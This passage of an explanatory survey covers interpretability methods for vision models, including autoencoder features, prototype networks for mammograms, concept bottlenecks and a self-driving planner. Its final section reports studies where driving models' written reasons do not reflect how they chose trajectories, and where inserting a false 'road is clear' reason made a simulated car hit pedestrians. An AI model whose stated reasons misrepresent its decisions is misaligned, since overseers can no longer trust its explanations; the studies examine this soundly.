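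Subtracting 3 × (0, 1) from the original activations switches off the written-word feature. The activations become (2.8, 0.8), the preference falls to −2.6, and the probability of "iPod" drops to about 7%. Because this leaves the reconstruction error in place, the result reflects only the change to the chosen feature. Gu, Beattie and colleagues edit features this way for the same reason in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026).

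Switching off a feature in a final linear layer only confirms an effect that can already be calculated from the feature's activation and weights. It is more informative to switch off a feature in an earlier layer, because the program must then run all the later layers again, and they may amplify the change or compensate for it.

Goh and colleagues tested CLIP's emotion units in this way. They gave the network a blank image, artificially raised one unit's activation in the last layer, and confirmed that the logit for the corresponding emotion word rose. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) applied the idea to misleading text by identifying and suppressing the parts of CLIP's self-attention that respond to written words. This restored correct object labels in five versions of CLIP, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. This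 result and Kauffmann and colleagues' repair of the garbage-truck classifier are good evidence that text-reading parts cause such mistakes, although both repairs changed many parts at once and so do not isolate the effect of a single unit.

### A feature's label is a hypothesis

A person or a language model has to propose the names in the apple example, such as "fruit" and "paper", because the autoencoder does not supply them. The same is true of Achtibat and colleagues' "animal on branch". If switching a feature off changes the output, the feature matters to the decision, but its name may still be wrong.

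Gu and colleagues found pairs of features that were active on nearly the same images and regions but represented different properties, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was. To distinguish these features, the researchers increased or decreased the activation of one and used a decoder to convert the altered activations back into an image.

They also tested how well different kinds of evidence predict a feature's behaviour. For each of 1,000 features, a language model saw pairs of similar photographs and chose which one activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. With only a written description of the feature, it was right 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the photographs and the network. With example images of high and low activation instead, it was right 68% to 77% of the time. Adding the altered pictures improved seven of the eight results,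 but by less than two percentage points. Written labels evidently leave out much of what determines a feature's activation.

A feature may be active at one patch because of something in another, since self-attention moves information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) found that, in CLIP, the patches an attribution method identified as causes restored a feature's activation much better than the patches where the feature was most active. Someone who names a feature after the patches where it is most active may therefore be describing the wrong part of the image.

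Even counts of features depend on how researchers assign the labels. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examined 5,000 features in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. For each feature, another model proposed one label from the images that activated it and one from the texts. The researchers counted a feature as multimodal if the two labels had a similarity above 0.8, which gave 132 features. A threshold of 0.7 would have given 223, and 0.9 would have given 23.

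### Testing features against human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoder features with concepts that people had already marked in photographs. One collection of photographs had 312 annotated properties of birds, such as a striped breast, and the other had 80 kinds of everyday object. The researchers trained four types of autoencoder, with between 128 and 4,096 features, on CLIP and on DINOv2, a network trained without labels.

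They measured the match between a feature and a concept with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose that a feature is active on 50 photographs, 40 of which show a striped breast, and that the collection has 80 such photographs. Precision is 40/50 = 0.8, recall is 40/80 = 0.5, and

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62.

Because an autoencoder may split one concept among several features, the researchers also let small groups of features count as a match.

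A feature can match a concept just because the two tend to occur together. In one autoencoder, the top four images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one property. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object had been removed from one picture.

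Their score for the bird pairs is the average change in the features for the added property minus the average change in the features for the removed property. Suppose 100 edits replace a plain breast with a striped one. If the "striped" features switch on in 60 pairs and off in five, the first average is (60 − 5)/100 = 0.55. If the "plain" features switch on in ten pairs and off in 40, the second is (10 − 40)/100 = −0.30. The score is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85, out of a maximum of 2.

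Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test and trained ones scored clearly higher, so training had produced features that respond to the right changes. But all types of autoencoder matched the annotations much less closely than linear classifiers trained directly on the annotated concepts. CLIP's activations therefore contained information about these concepts that the autoencoders had not separated into individual features.

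Making an autoencoder larger did not reliably help. On the bird photographs, one common type matched the annotations better as it grew from 128 to 2,048 features, but beyond a moderate size its features responded less well to the edits. More features give more chances for a coincidental match, and even untrained autoencoders matched better as they grew.

The edited pictures are imperfect controls. In a blind recheck, people rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. The method also cannot evaluate features for unannotated concepts, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would most want to find.

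### Good reconstruction, poor explanations

Researchers often judge autoencoders by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether high explained variance is associated with understandable features. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three autoencoder types, three vision networks and three image collections. Explained variance ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

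To measure interpretability, they divided each image into 16 squares and had one model describe each square in words. A language model then read the descriptions of squares from five images, along with a feature's activation in each square, and proposed what the feature represented. It used that proposal to predict the feature's activations in ten other images. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, averaged over features.

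The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The autoencoder with the lowest score had an explained variance of 0.95, so it rebuilt the activations well from features that the language model could hardly predict. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with each other.

Some of the scores may be low because the descriptions leave out visual detail. The researchers compared the language model's scores with those of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62. But the comparison covered only two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The study is more reliable as evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee understandable features than as a measure of how understandable the features are.

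In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore account for most of the variation while missing rare features, and a rare feature may be what decided an unusual case.

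They also ran a test on language models that resembles the randomisation test for heat maps. They fixed part of an autoencoder at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting values, and trained the rest. These restricted versions did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
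| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output as intended | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions were only partly random. In one, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. The results show that these measures do not reliably detect whether an autoencoder has found the right features, but trained features may still be meaningful. Klotz and colleagues' test did separate trained from untrained autoencoders in vision, but that was an easier distinction because their untrained autoencoders had learned nothing.

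### Transcoders and circuits

An autoencoder describes a layer's activations as features but does not show how those features produce later ones. A circuit is a map of these influences, with features as points and arrows from each feature to the later ones it affects. Researchers use transcoders to draw such maps for transformers.

In each transformer layer, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each patch separately after self-attention. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input through a set of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. The transcoder's output is a weighted sum of these features, so a researcher can calculate how much each one adds to the activations the next layer receives.

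Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested an extended version on CLIP. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the MLP output of layer j from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_j = Σ_{i≤j} z_i W_{i→j},

where z_i holds the features of layer i and W_{i→j} their effects on layer j. The predictions usually explained 89% to 95% of the variance. The researchers then replaced CLIP's MLPs with the transcoder and measured accuracy on photographs with 100 possible labels. Besides the patches, CLIP has a summary token, an extra list of numbers that collects information for the final label. These are the results for one version of CLIP:

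| MLPs replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| Last five layers | 80.4% |
| Last nine layers | 75.4% |
| All 12 layers | 68.9% |
| All 12 layers, for the summary token only | 80.9% |

Small errors in early layers evidently build up as later layers process them. Replacing the MLPs only for the summary token did no harm, but this was a much easier test because the original network still processed all the patches. A circuit drawn from the full replacement would describe a noticeably less accurate classifier than CLIP.

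The researchers also calculated how much each layer contributed to the final layer's output, ŷ. If c_i is the part of ŷ that comes from layer i, that layer's share is (c_i · ŷ)/|ŷ|². For example, if two layers contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), the output is (3, 4) and their shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. Removing the layer with the largest share lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers gave 80.6%.

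Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the shares are faithful, but the other two image collections support this less clearly. On one, removing the top layer lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. On the other, keeping the top four layers gave 60.0% accuracy, hardly better than the 59.7% after removing the top layer.

These tests concern whole layers, not named features, so they do not yet provide a circuit for any single decision. The transcoder also does not explain self-attention. In the apple photograph, self-attention would have to carry information from the patches with the word "iPod" to the summary token, so a circuit made only of MLP features would miss that step.

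## Breast-imaging models built to show their reasons

Post hoc explanations, including circuits drawn with transcoders, can leave out steps that affected a decision. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models whose explanation is the computation itself rather than rely on post hoc explanations.

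Rudin mainly argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If a simple model agrees with a network in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. Even a simple model that almost always agrees with the network may use different inputs. She gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in US data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions even though the model never used race.

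A narrow statement about a model can be exactly right even if the rest of the model's computation is unknown. For example, removing the copyright tag from a horse photograph stopped the PASCAL classifier from recognising the horse. Rudin's conclusion that explanations "must be wrong" applies to explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but not to narrow statements like this one.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, calling the trade-off a myth. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age and number of arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. Single pixels are not meaningful in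 the way these measurements are, and for images Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. She also acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing, expertise and time to build.

She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Under either rule, someone has to measure the difference in accuracy.

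### Comparing patches with stored patches

Rudin and her colleagues built an interpretable image classifier called ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) describe in *This Looks Like That*. It identifies 200 species of birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers.
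2. The network compares every patch with its stored patches, called prototypes, of which it has ten for each species. It subtracts the matching numbers in the two lists, squares the differences and adds them up to get a distance, d.
3. It turns each distance into a similarity score, s = ln((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small number that keeps the score finite when d is 0. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the most similar patch.
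4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results to get the logit for a species.

This example uses two patches, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9), and ε = 0.0001. Species A has a head prototype and a wing prototype, and species B has only a head prototype.

| Prototype | Distance to patch 1 | Distance to patch 2 | Best similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's head, (0.8, 0.3) | 0.01 | 0.85 | 4.61 |
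| A's wing, (0.2, 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| B's head, (0.4, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 2.16 |

At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The logit for A is therefore 4.61 + 3.04 − 0.5 × 2.16 = 6.57, and the logit for B is 2.16 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 3.04) = −1.66. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasons such as "this is not species B". If those weights were exactly zero, the logits would be 7.65 and 2.16.

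Training also moves the patches of each photograph closer to prototypes of the right species and further from the others. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so users can see a real picture. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation matched the bird's head to a head prototype (similarity 6.499) and its wing to a wing prototype (4.392).

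Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same convolutional layers. Across six designs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the ordinary network's to 3.5 points below it. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best networks of the time, but a full explanation then involves 30 prototypes per species.

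The weighted sum faithfully describes the last steps because the network computes its logits that way. It does not explain how the convolutional layers produced the list of numbers for each patch.

### Prototypes for breast lesions

When Rudin's group trained ProtoPNet on mammograms, it reached high accuracy by using parts of the image that had no medical relevance. Its built-in explanations did not prevent these shortcuts, but they helped the researchers notice them. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a version trained to use medically relevant regions.

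IAIA-BL first classifies the edge, or margin, of a lump as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (spiky). It has 11 prototypes for these three types. A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on a small number of training images, and the training loss penalised prototypes that matched anything outside the marked area. To score each prototype, IAIA-BL averages the similarity scores of the nine closest matches among 196 image patches, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the closest match.

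A second step predicts cancer from the three margin scores alone:

y = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated,

probability of cancer = 1/(1 + e^(−(y − 155)/100)).

Raising the spiculated score by 10 adds 60 to y, which multiplies the odds of cancer by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Raising the circumscribed score by 10 divides the odds by about 5. The formula is short enough for a radiologist to dispute, for instance by questioning whether an indistinct margin should lower the odds of cancer.

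Barnett and colleagues tested the network on 78 images (75 for cancer) and compared it with an ordinary VGG-16 network:

| AUC | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 | – |
| Cancer | 0.84 | – | 0.87 | 0.91 |

IAIA-BL matched VGG-16 at classifying margins but scored slightly lower at predicting cancer. The test was too small to show whether the difference is real, since the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's cancer AUC ran from 0.74 to 0.94. The radiologists had more information than the network, but they were estimating probabilities, which they don't normally do.

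The researchers also measured how much of each prototype's most strongly matching area lay on the lesion. For IAIA-BL the share was 94%, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet and 45% for Grad-CAM maps of VGG-16. The share on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked was lower, at 41% for IAIA-BL and 24% for ProtoPNet. These figures measure agreement with a radiologist, which IAIA-BL's training had specifically rewarded.

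Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being cancer, so a prediction of 5% leads to the same action as one of 95%. Barnett and colleagues therefore think that a probability alone is of little use to a radiologist and that the model's reasons matter more. They did not test whether radiologists made better decisions when given those reasons.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

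A prototype explanation makes sense only if the patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds. They added noise to part of a photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, too little for a person to notice. The networks still classified the species correctly, but a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach with a high similarity score.

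In their other experiment, the researchers saved the photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained new networks. Such a difference might arise without deliberate manipulation if training images came from different sources. When the researchers switched the test photographs of those species from compressed to uncompressed versions, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, even though the two versions looked almost the same.

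The networks had evidently learned to use compression traces as a shortcut, even though their explanations showed matching parts of birds. This is a more serious problem for medicine than the added noise, because hospitals use different machines and file settings. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy.

A pair of matching patches also does not show whether colour, shape or something else made them similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore supplements the network's built-in explanation with a post hoc explanation of each prototype.

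User studies have also produced disappointing results. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested two prototype-based explanations and two kinds of heat map, one of them from Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to choose the correct prediction from four shown with explanations, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their judgements of similarity also differed from the similarities that the prototype networks computed.

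Kim and colleagues had already simplified the explanations. One of the networks, ProtoTree, uses a decision tree with 511 branching points, and people in a pilot study found its full explanation overwhelming. Most participants were not experts on birds, so radiologists might do better with mammograms. Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. This preference could lead to more errors, since the explanations did little to help them detect mistakes.

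Illustrating each prototype with several patches could improve the explanations by letting users see what the patches have in common. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people scored 62.1% with explanations of this kind. They scored 51.5%, not significantly better than guessing, with ProtoPNet's explanations.

### Mirai and the difference between two breasts

The Mirai network uses four screening mammograms, two of each breast, to estimate a patient's risk of developing breast cancer within one to five years. Its developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients, and it performed well in tests at seven hospitals. Convolutional layers process each image, and a transformer combines the results into a risk score that comes with no explanation.

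Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found a clue to how Mirai works when they used datasets with images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they supplied a mirror image as the other breast, and every risk score was low. They then took complete examinations and replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. The scores were again consistently low, even for patients with lesions that needed attention. Mirai therefore seemed to depend on differences between the breasts. This test alone was not conclusive, however, because perfectly symmetrical breasts are unlike anything in Mirai's training data.

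The researchers then built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's convolutional layers but replaces the transformer with a simple comparison. In each of the two views, it measures the difference between the left and right breast at many locations and finds the small window where the difference is largest. The risk score is the average of these two differences. A user can see the windows as red boxes on the mammogram.

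They compared the models on 41,988 screening examinations from 16,314 patients at Emory University, although fewer patients had enough follow-up for the longer periods.

| Risk within | AUC, Mirai | AUC, AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar, but the difference was statistically significant for every period. AsymMirai's advantage over random guessing (an AUC of 0.5) was about 15% smaller than Mirai's at one year and about a quarter smaller at five years. Rudin, who also worked on the study, would ban a black box only if an equally accurate interpretable model existed, so her rule would still allow hospitals to use Mirai.

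AsymMirai also only partly explains Mirai. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so AsymMirai's scores account for about half of the variation in Mirai's. When the models disagree about a patient, AsymMirai cannot show why Mirai gave its score.

The red boxes can make mistakes easier to recognise. One patient with implants got a moderate risk score because one image left out an implant, which created a false difference between the breasts. Mirai, the less understandable model, correctly gave this patient a low score. In another case, poor positioning of the breast led to a high score. Mirai also gave that patient a fairly high score, but its output didn't show that positioning might be the cause.

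The researchers also used the boxes to check whether AsymMirai marked the same tissue in successive examinations. Among 183 patients whose boxes had hardly moved, AsymMirai predicted cancer within three years with an AUC of 0.92. The result is promising, but the researchers chose the cut-off for "hardly moved" after looking at the same data. They also found that most patients with stable boxes showed little change between examinations and had a low risk of cancer.

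AsymMirai also inherited weaker performance for African American patients from Mirai's convolutional layers. Its three-year AUC was 0.63 for these patients and 0.73 for White patients, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for Mirai. The researchers attribute the gap to Mirai's training data, which included few African American patients. The red boxes show where the layers found a difference but not why the layers are less reliable for some groups.

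### Concepts as a compulsory step

A red box shows where a difference is, but not what it is called. A concept bottleneck model is meant to provide names by first predicting scores for a list of named concepts from the image, then predicting the label from those scores alone. IAIA-BL is similar in that its prediction of cancer depends only on three named margin scores.

A doctor can correct a concept score and see how the diagnosis changes, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. In a model for skin lesions, the concepts might include "red colour" and "abnormal border". Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the original method in 2020. It needs training images that people have labelled with every concept, which is expensive, and someone has to think of the right concepts. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that accuracy may fall if the task depends strongly on concepts missing from the list.

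A subtler problem is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information that their names do not express. Suppose two species of bird both have grey wings, but the first step usually gives "grey wings" a score of 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other. A user would read both scores as "yes", but the second step could use the difference to tell the species apart.

With enough concepts, their names may not matter to the model's accuracy. Suppose a network has two activations, a1 and a2, and computes a logit of 3·a1 − a2. Someone adds two concepts with random names, "umbrella" = a1 + a2 and "Tuesday" = a1 − a2. The second step can then compute "umbrella" + 2 · "Tuesday", which equals the original logit, so the model is as accurate as before even though its explanation is meaningless.

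*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated leakage in an existing method, VLG-CBM, by replacing its concepts with random words. The resulting model identified birds almost as accurately as an ordinary network, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. VLG-CBM had labelled each concept only on images of the species it was supposed to describe, so learning a concept was nearly the same as learning the species.

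One way to limit leakage is to let only a few concepts influence each decision. De Santis and colleagues calculate each concept's contribution by multiplying its score by its weight and ignoring the sign, then count the fewest concepts needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the count is 3, because the first three add up to 9.5 out of 10.

### Taking the concepts from the network

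De Santis and colleagues also developed M-CBM, which takes its concepts from a trained network instead of from a list written in advance. A sparse autoencoder separates the network's activations into features. GPT-4.1, a language model that can process images, then proposes a name for each feature based on ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not.

That name may be wrong, so M-CBM does not use the autoencoder's features directly. Instead, GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in each of up to about 1,000 images, and the researchers train a new layer to predict these marks. A final layer predicts the label from the new layer's concept scores.

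The table shows accuracy when an average of five concepts accounted for 95% of the contributions. The last column gives the best result among the earlier methods the researchers tested.

| Images | Original network | M-CBM | Best earlier bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

M-CBM clearly improved on the earlier methods but was still 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. The gap was largest for skin lesions, the only medical task of the three.

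It did not eliminate leakage either. On the bird photographs, real concepts gave better accuracy than random words when three to five concepts contributed to a decision, but about the same accuracy when ten or more did. Limiting the number of concepts therefore makes their names matter more, but it also reduces accuracy.

For one skin lesion, M-CBM wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, mainly because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. When the researchers set that concept's score to zero, the diagnosis changed to the correct one. A dermatologist could have found and corrected this error by checking the explanation against the lesion. But the step from image to concept is still a black box, so the explanation does not show why the network detected the nests.

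## A self-driving car that tells its driver what it has recognised

A safety driver sits at the wheel of an experimental self-driving car in case it makes a mistake. The driver may have only seconds to compare a named concept with the road, less time than a dermatologist has to compare one with a lesion. In September 2026, *Nature* published a study that tested concept explanations in a real car. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, shows the driver concepts such as "close to cyclist" while the car is moving. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), described an earlier version of the study.

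### From concepts to a trajectory

The planner is the part of the software that decides where the car should go. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that the planner turns data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) into a summary of the surroundings. It then scores possible trajectories (paths the car could follow over the next few seconds) and chooses one. A person looking at the summary cannot understand it.

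CW-Net sits between the summary and the scoring. Its concepts are named driving situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and several can apply to the same scene. The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled examples to estimate the probability of each concept. The final stage of the planner must use these estimates when it scores the trajectories. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's choices, so that the concepts would not change how the car drove.

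A simplified example shows how a concept can decide what the car does. Suppose that driving on always scores 1, and that stopping scores

3 · vehicle + 4 · cyclist − 1,

where "vehicle" and "cyclist" are the probabilities of "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". If they are 0.9 and 0.05, stopping scores 2.7 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.9, so the car stops. If the vehicle probability were 0.1, stopping would score −0.5 and the car would drive on. The cyclist adds only 0.2, which makes no difference to the decision. A driver who sees both probabilities on the display can tell that the planner is not stopping for the cyclist, even if there is one ahead.

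CW-Net is a kind of concept bottleneck model, so its concept scores are open to leakage.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the work, reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% in tests against leading driving algorithms. This is an average, so driving could still be worse in rare situations. The team also used an older experimental planner with known gaps, so adding concepts to a better planner may affect driving performance differently.

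### The cone and the cyclist

On a private test track, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov attributes the mistake to the planner's training data.

In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver inferred that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have caused a collision, and a backup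 braking system had stopped the car each time.

This is the most convincing case for CW-Net, because the car's behaviour looked perfectly safe from the driver's seat. It also contradicts Motional's claim, as Tomov writes it, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. In this case the backup system triggered it, and the display covers only the planner. The low cyclist probability was a useful warning, but the researchers needed further analysis to find out why the car had stopped.

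In a third test, which involved parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a version of CW-Net that computes the concepts in parallel with the planner's decision instead of passing them to the final stage. Its explanations were therefore post hoc, and the argument that the concepts must have affected the trajectory does not apply.

### What better forecasts can show

The track tests were case studies, so the researchers also ran studies online. In the preprint, 120 people rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken first idea about the car's behaviour. This measures whether the concepts can help people correct a particular misunderstanding, which is easier than predicting what a car will do next.

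The published paper reports two online studies, according to The Rundown. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. The other had 99 participants and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour. In the larger study, this included surprising events.

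Better predictions from people who see the concepts do not prove that the concepts caused the planner's decisions. If "approaching stopped vehicle" usually appears just before the car brakes, people can learn to expect braking even if something else causes both. In the larger study's recordings, a person was driving the car through Las Vegas. If participants were predicting the car's actual movements, the concepts helped them even though the concepts could not have caused those movements.

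The researchers' evidence about causes comes instead from the design of CW-Net. In the main version, the final stage uses the concept scores to choose a trajectory, so the scores are a step in the decision. Their names may still be wrong. In the cone test, the planner may have acted on a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", but something other than a stopped vehicle had produced the score. The paper's supplementary results also include errors in recognising concepts. One could check the effect of a single concept by setting its score to zero, as De Santis and colleagues did with a skin lesion, and seeing whether the trajectory changes.

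There is less evidence that a driver can react in time. The preprint did not measure reaction times. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a driver might spend reading the display. The cyclist test suggests that a driver could more realistically use the display to notice a pattern over several runs and be more careful the next time.

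### Reasons written in words

Other driving systems generate explanations in sentences. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and generates text. A vision-language-action model also generates an action, such as a trajectory. It might generate "slow down for the pedestrian" and then a trajectory in which the car slows down.

Many of these models work in two steps. From the input x, which includes the camera images and the car's recent movement, the model generates a written reason c. It then chooses a trajectory a with probability p(a | c, x), which depends on both the reason and the input. Because the second step also has access to the images, the model can brake for a pedestrian directly and ignore the reason. The reason and the braking would still agree in nearly every scene, since both depend on the pedestrian. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some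 designs choose the trajectory without using the text, because generating sentences is too slow for driving in real time.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. The paper compares two training stages of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, on 200 samples. The later stage often produced better trajectories even where a human judge found that the written reasons had stayed the same or become worse.

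Foutter and colleagues also trained a critic, a program that checks whether a model's description fits the image, its justification fits the description, and its action fits the justification. Rewarding a model for passing these checks made its reasons more consistent. But they acknowledge that a model can pass every check and still compute its action without using the text.

### Changing the stated reason

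A more direct test is to replace the reason and leave the images alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models and measured how far the trajectory moved on average. Any new wording can move it slightly, so they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase with the same meaning caused. For comparison, they also measured the shift when they blanked the camera images. The results are in metres:

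| Model | Reason deleted | Reason replaced with filler | Reason rewritten with a different decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION* | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

*On a different collection of driving scenes from the other three.

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than substituting a different decision. For ORION, the different decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. The meaning of the text did affect Alpamayo-1.5, but the shift was only about a fifth of that from blanking the cameras. Deleting its reason made almost no difference, so the model can apparently produce its usual trajectory without the text, although a wrong reason can change that trajectory.

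The researchers also checked whether unedited reasons matched the trajectories. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned going left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection. For Alpamayo-1.5 it did so in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. But many of Alpamayo's reasons concern small moves within a lane. On a bend, a car can nudge to the right and still end up further left than where it started, so the test may understate how well this model's reasons match its trajectories. By contrast, AutoVLA's reasons describe its direction well, but changing them has little effect.

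In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found the same contrast between accurate reasons and influential ones when they ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator. As the car approached a stopped car blocking its lane, ORION's reasons matched its actions at least 90% of the time. Alpamayo-1.5's matched only 13% of the time at medium distance, partly because the model was still writing that the car should brake when it had already slowed to a crawl.

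They then replaced the reasons on an empty road and found that the text changed ORION's plans regardless of its meaning. A reason that had earlier accompanied braking shortened the distance ORION planned in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it in 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, nearly twice as much.

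Alpamayo-1.5 slowed down when the inserted reason mentioned a car or a pedestrian and sped up when it called for acceleration. With an imaginary car in its reasons, it travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. The researchers also put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted the reason that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for another car in its lane. Without the inserted text, it had stopped every time.

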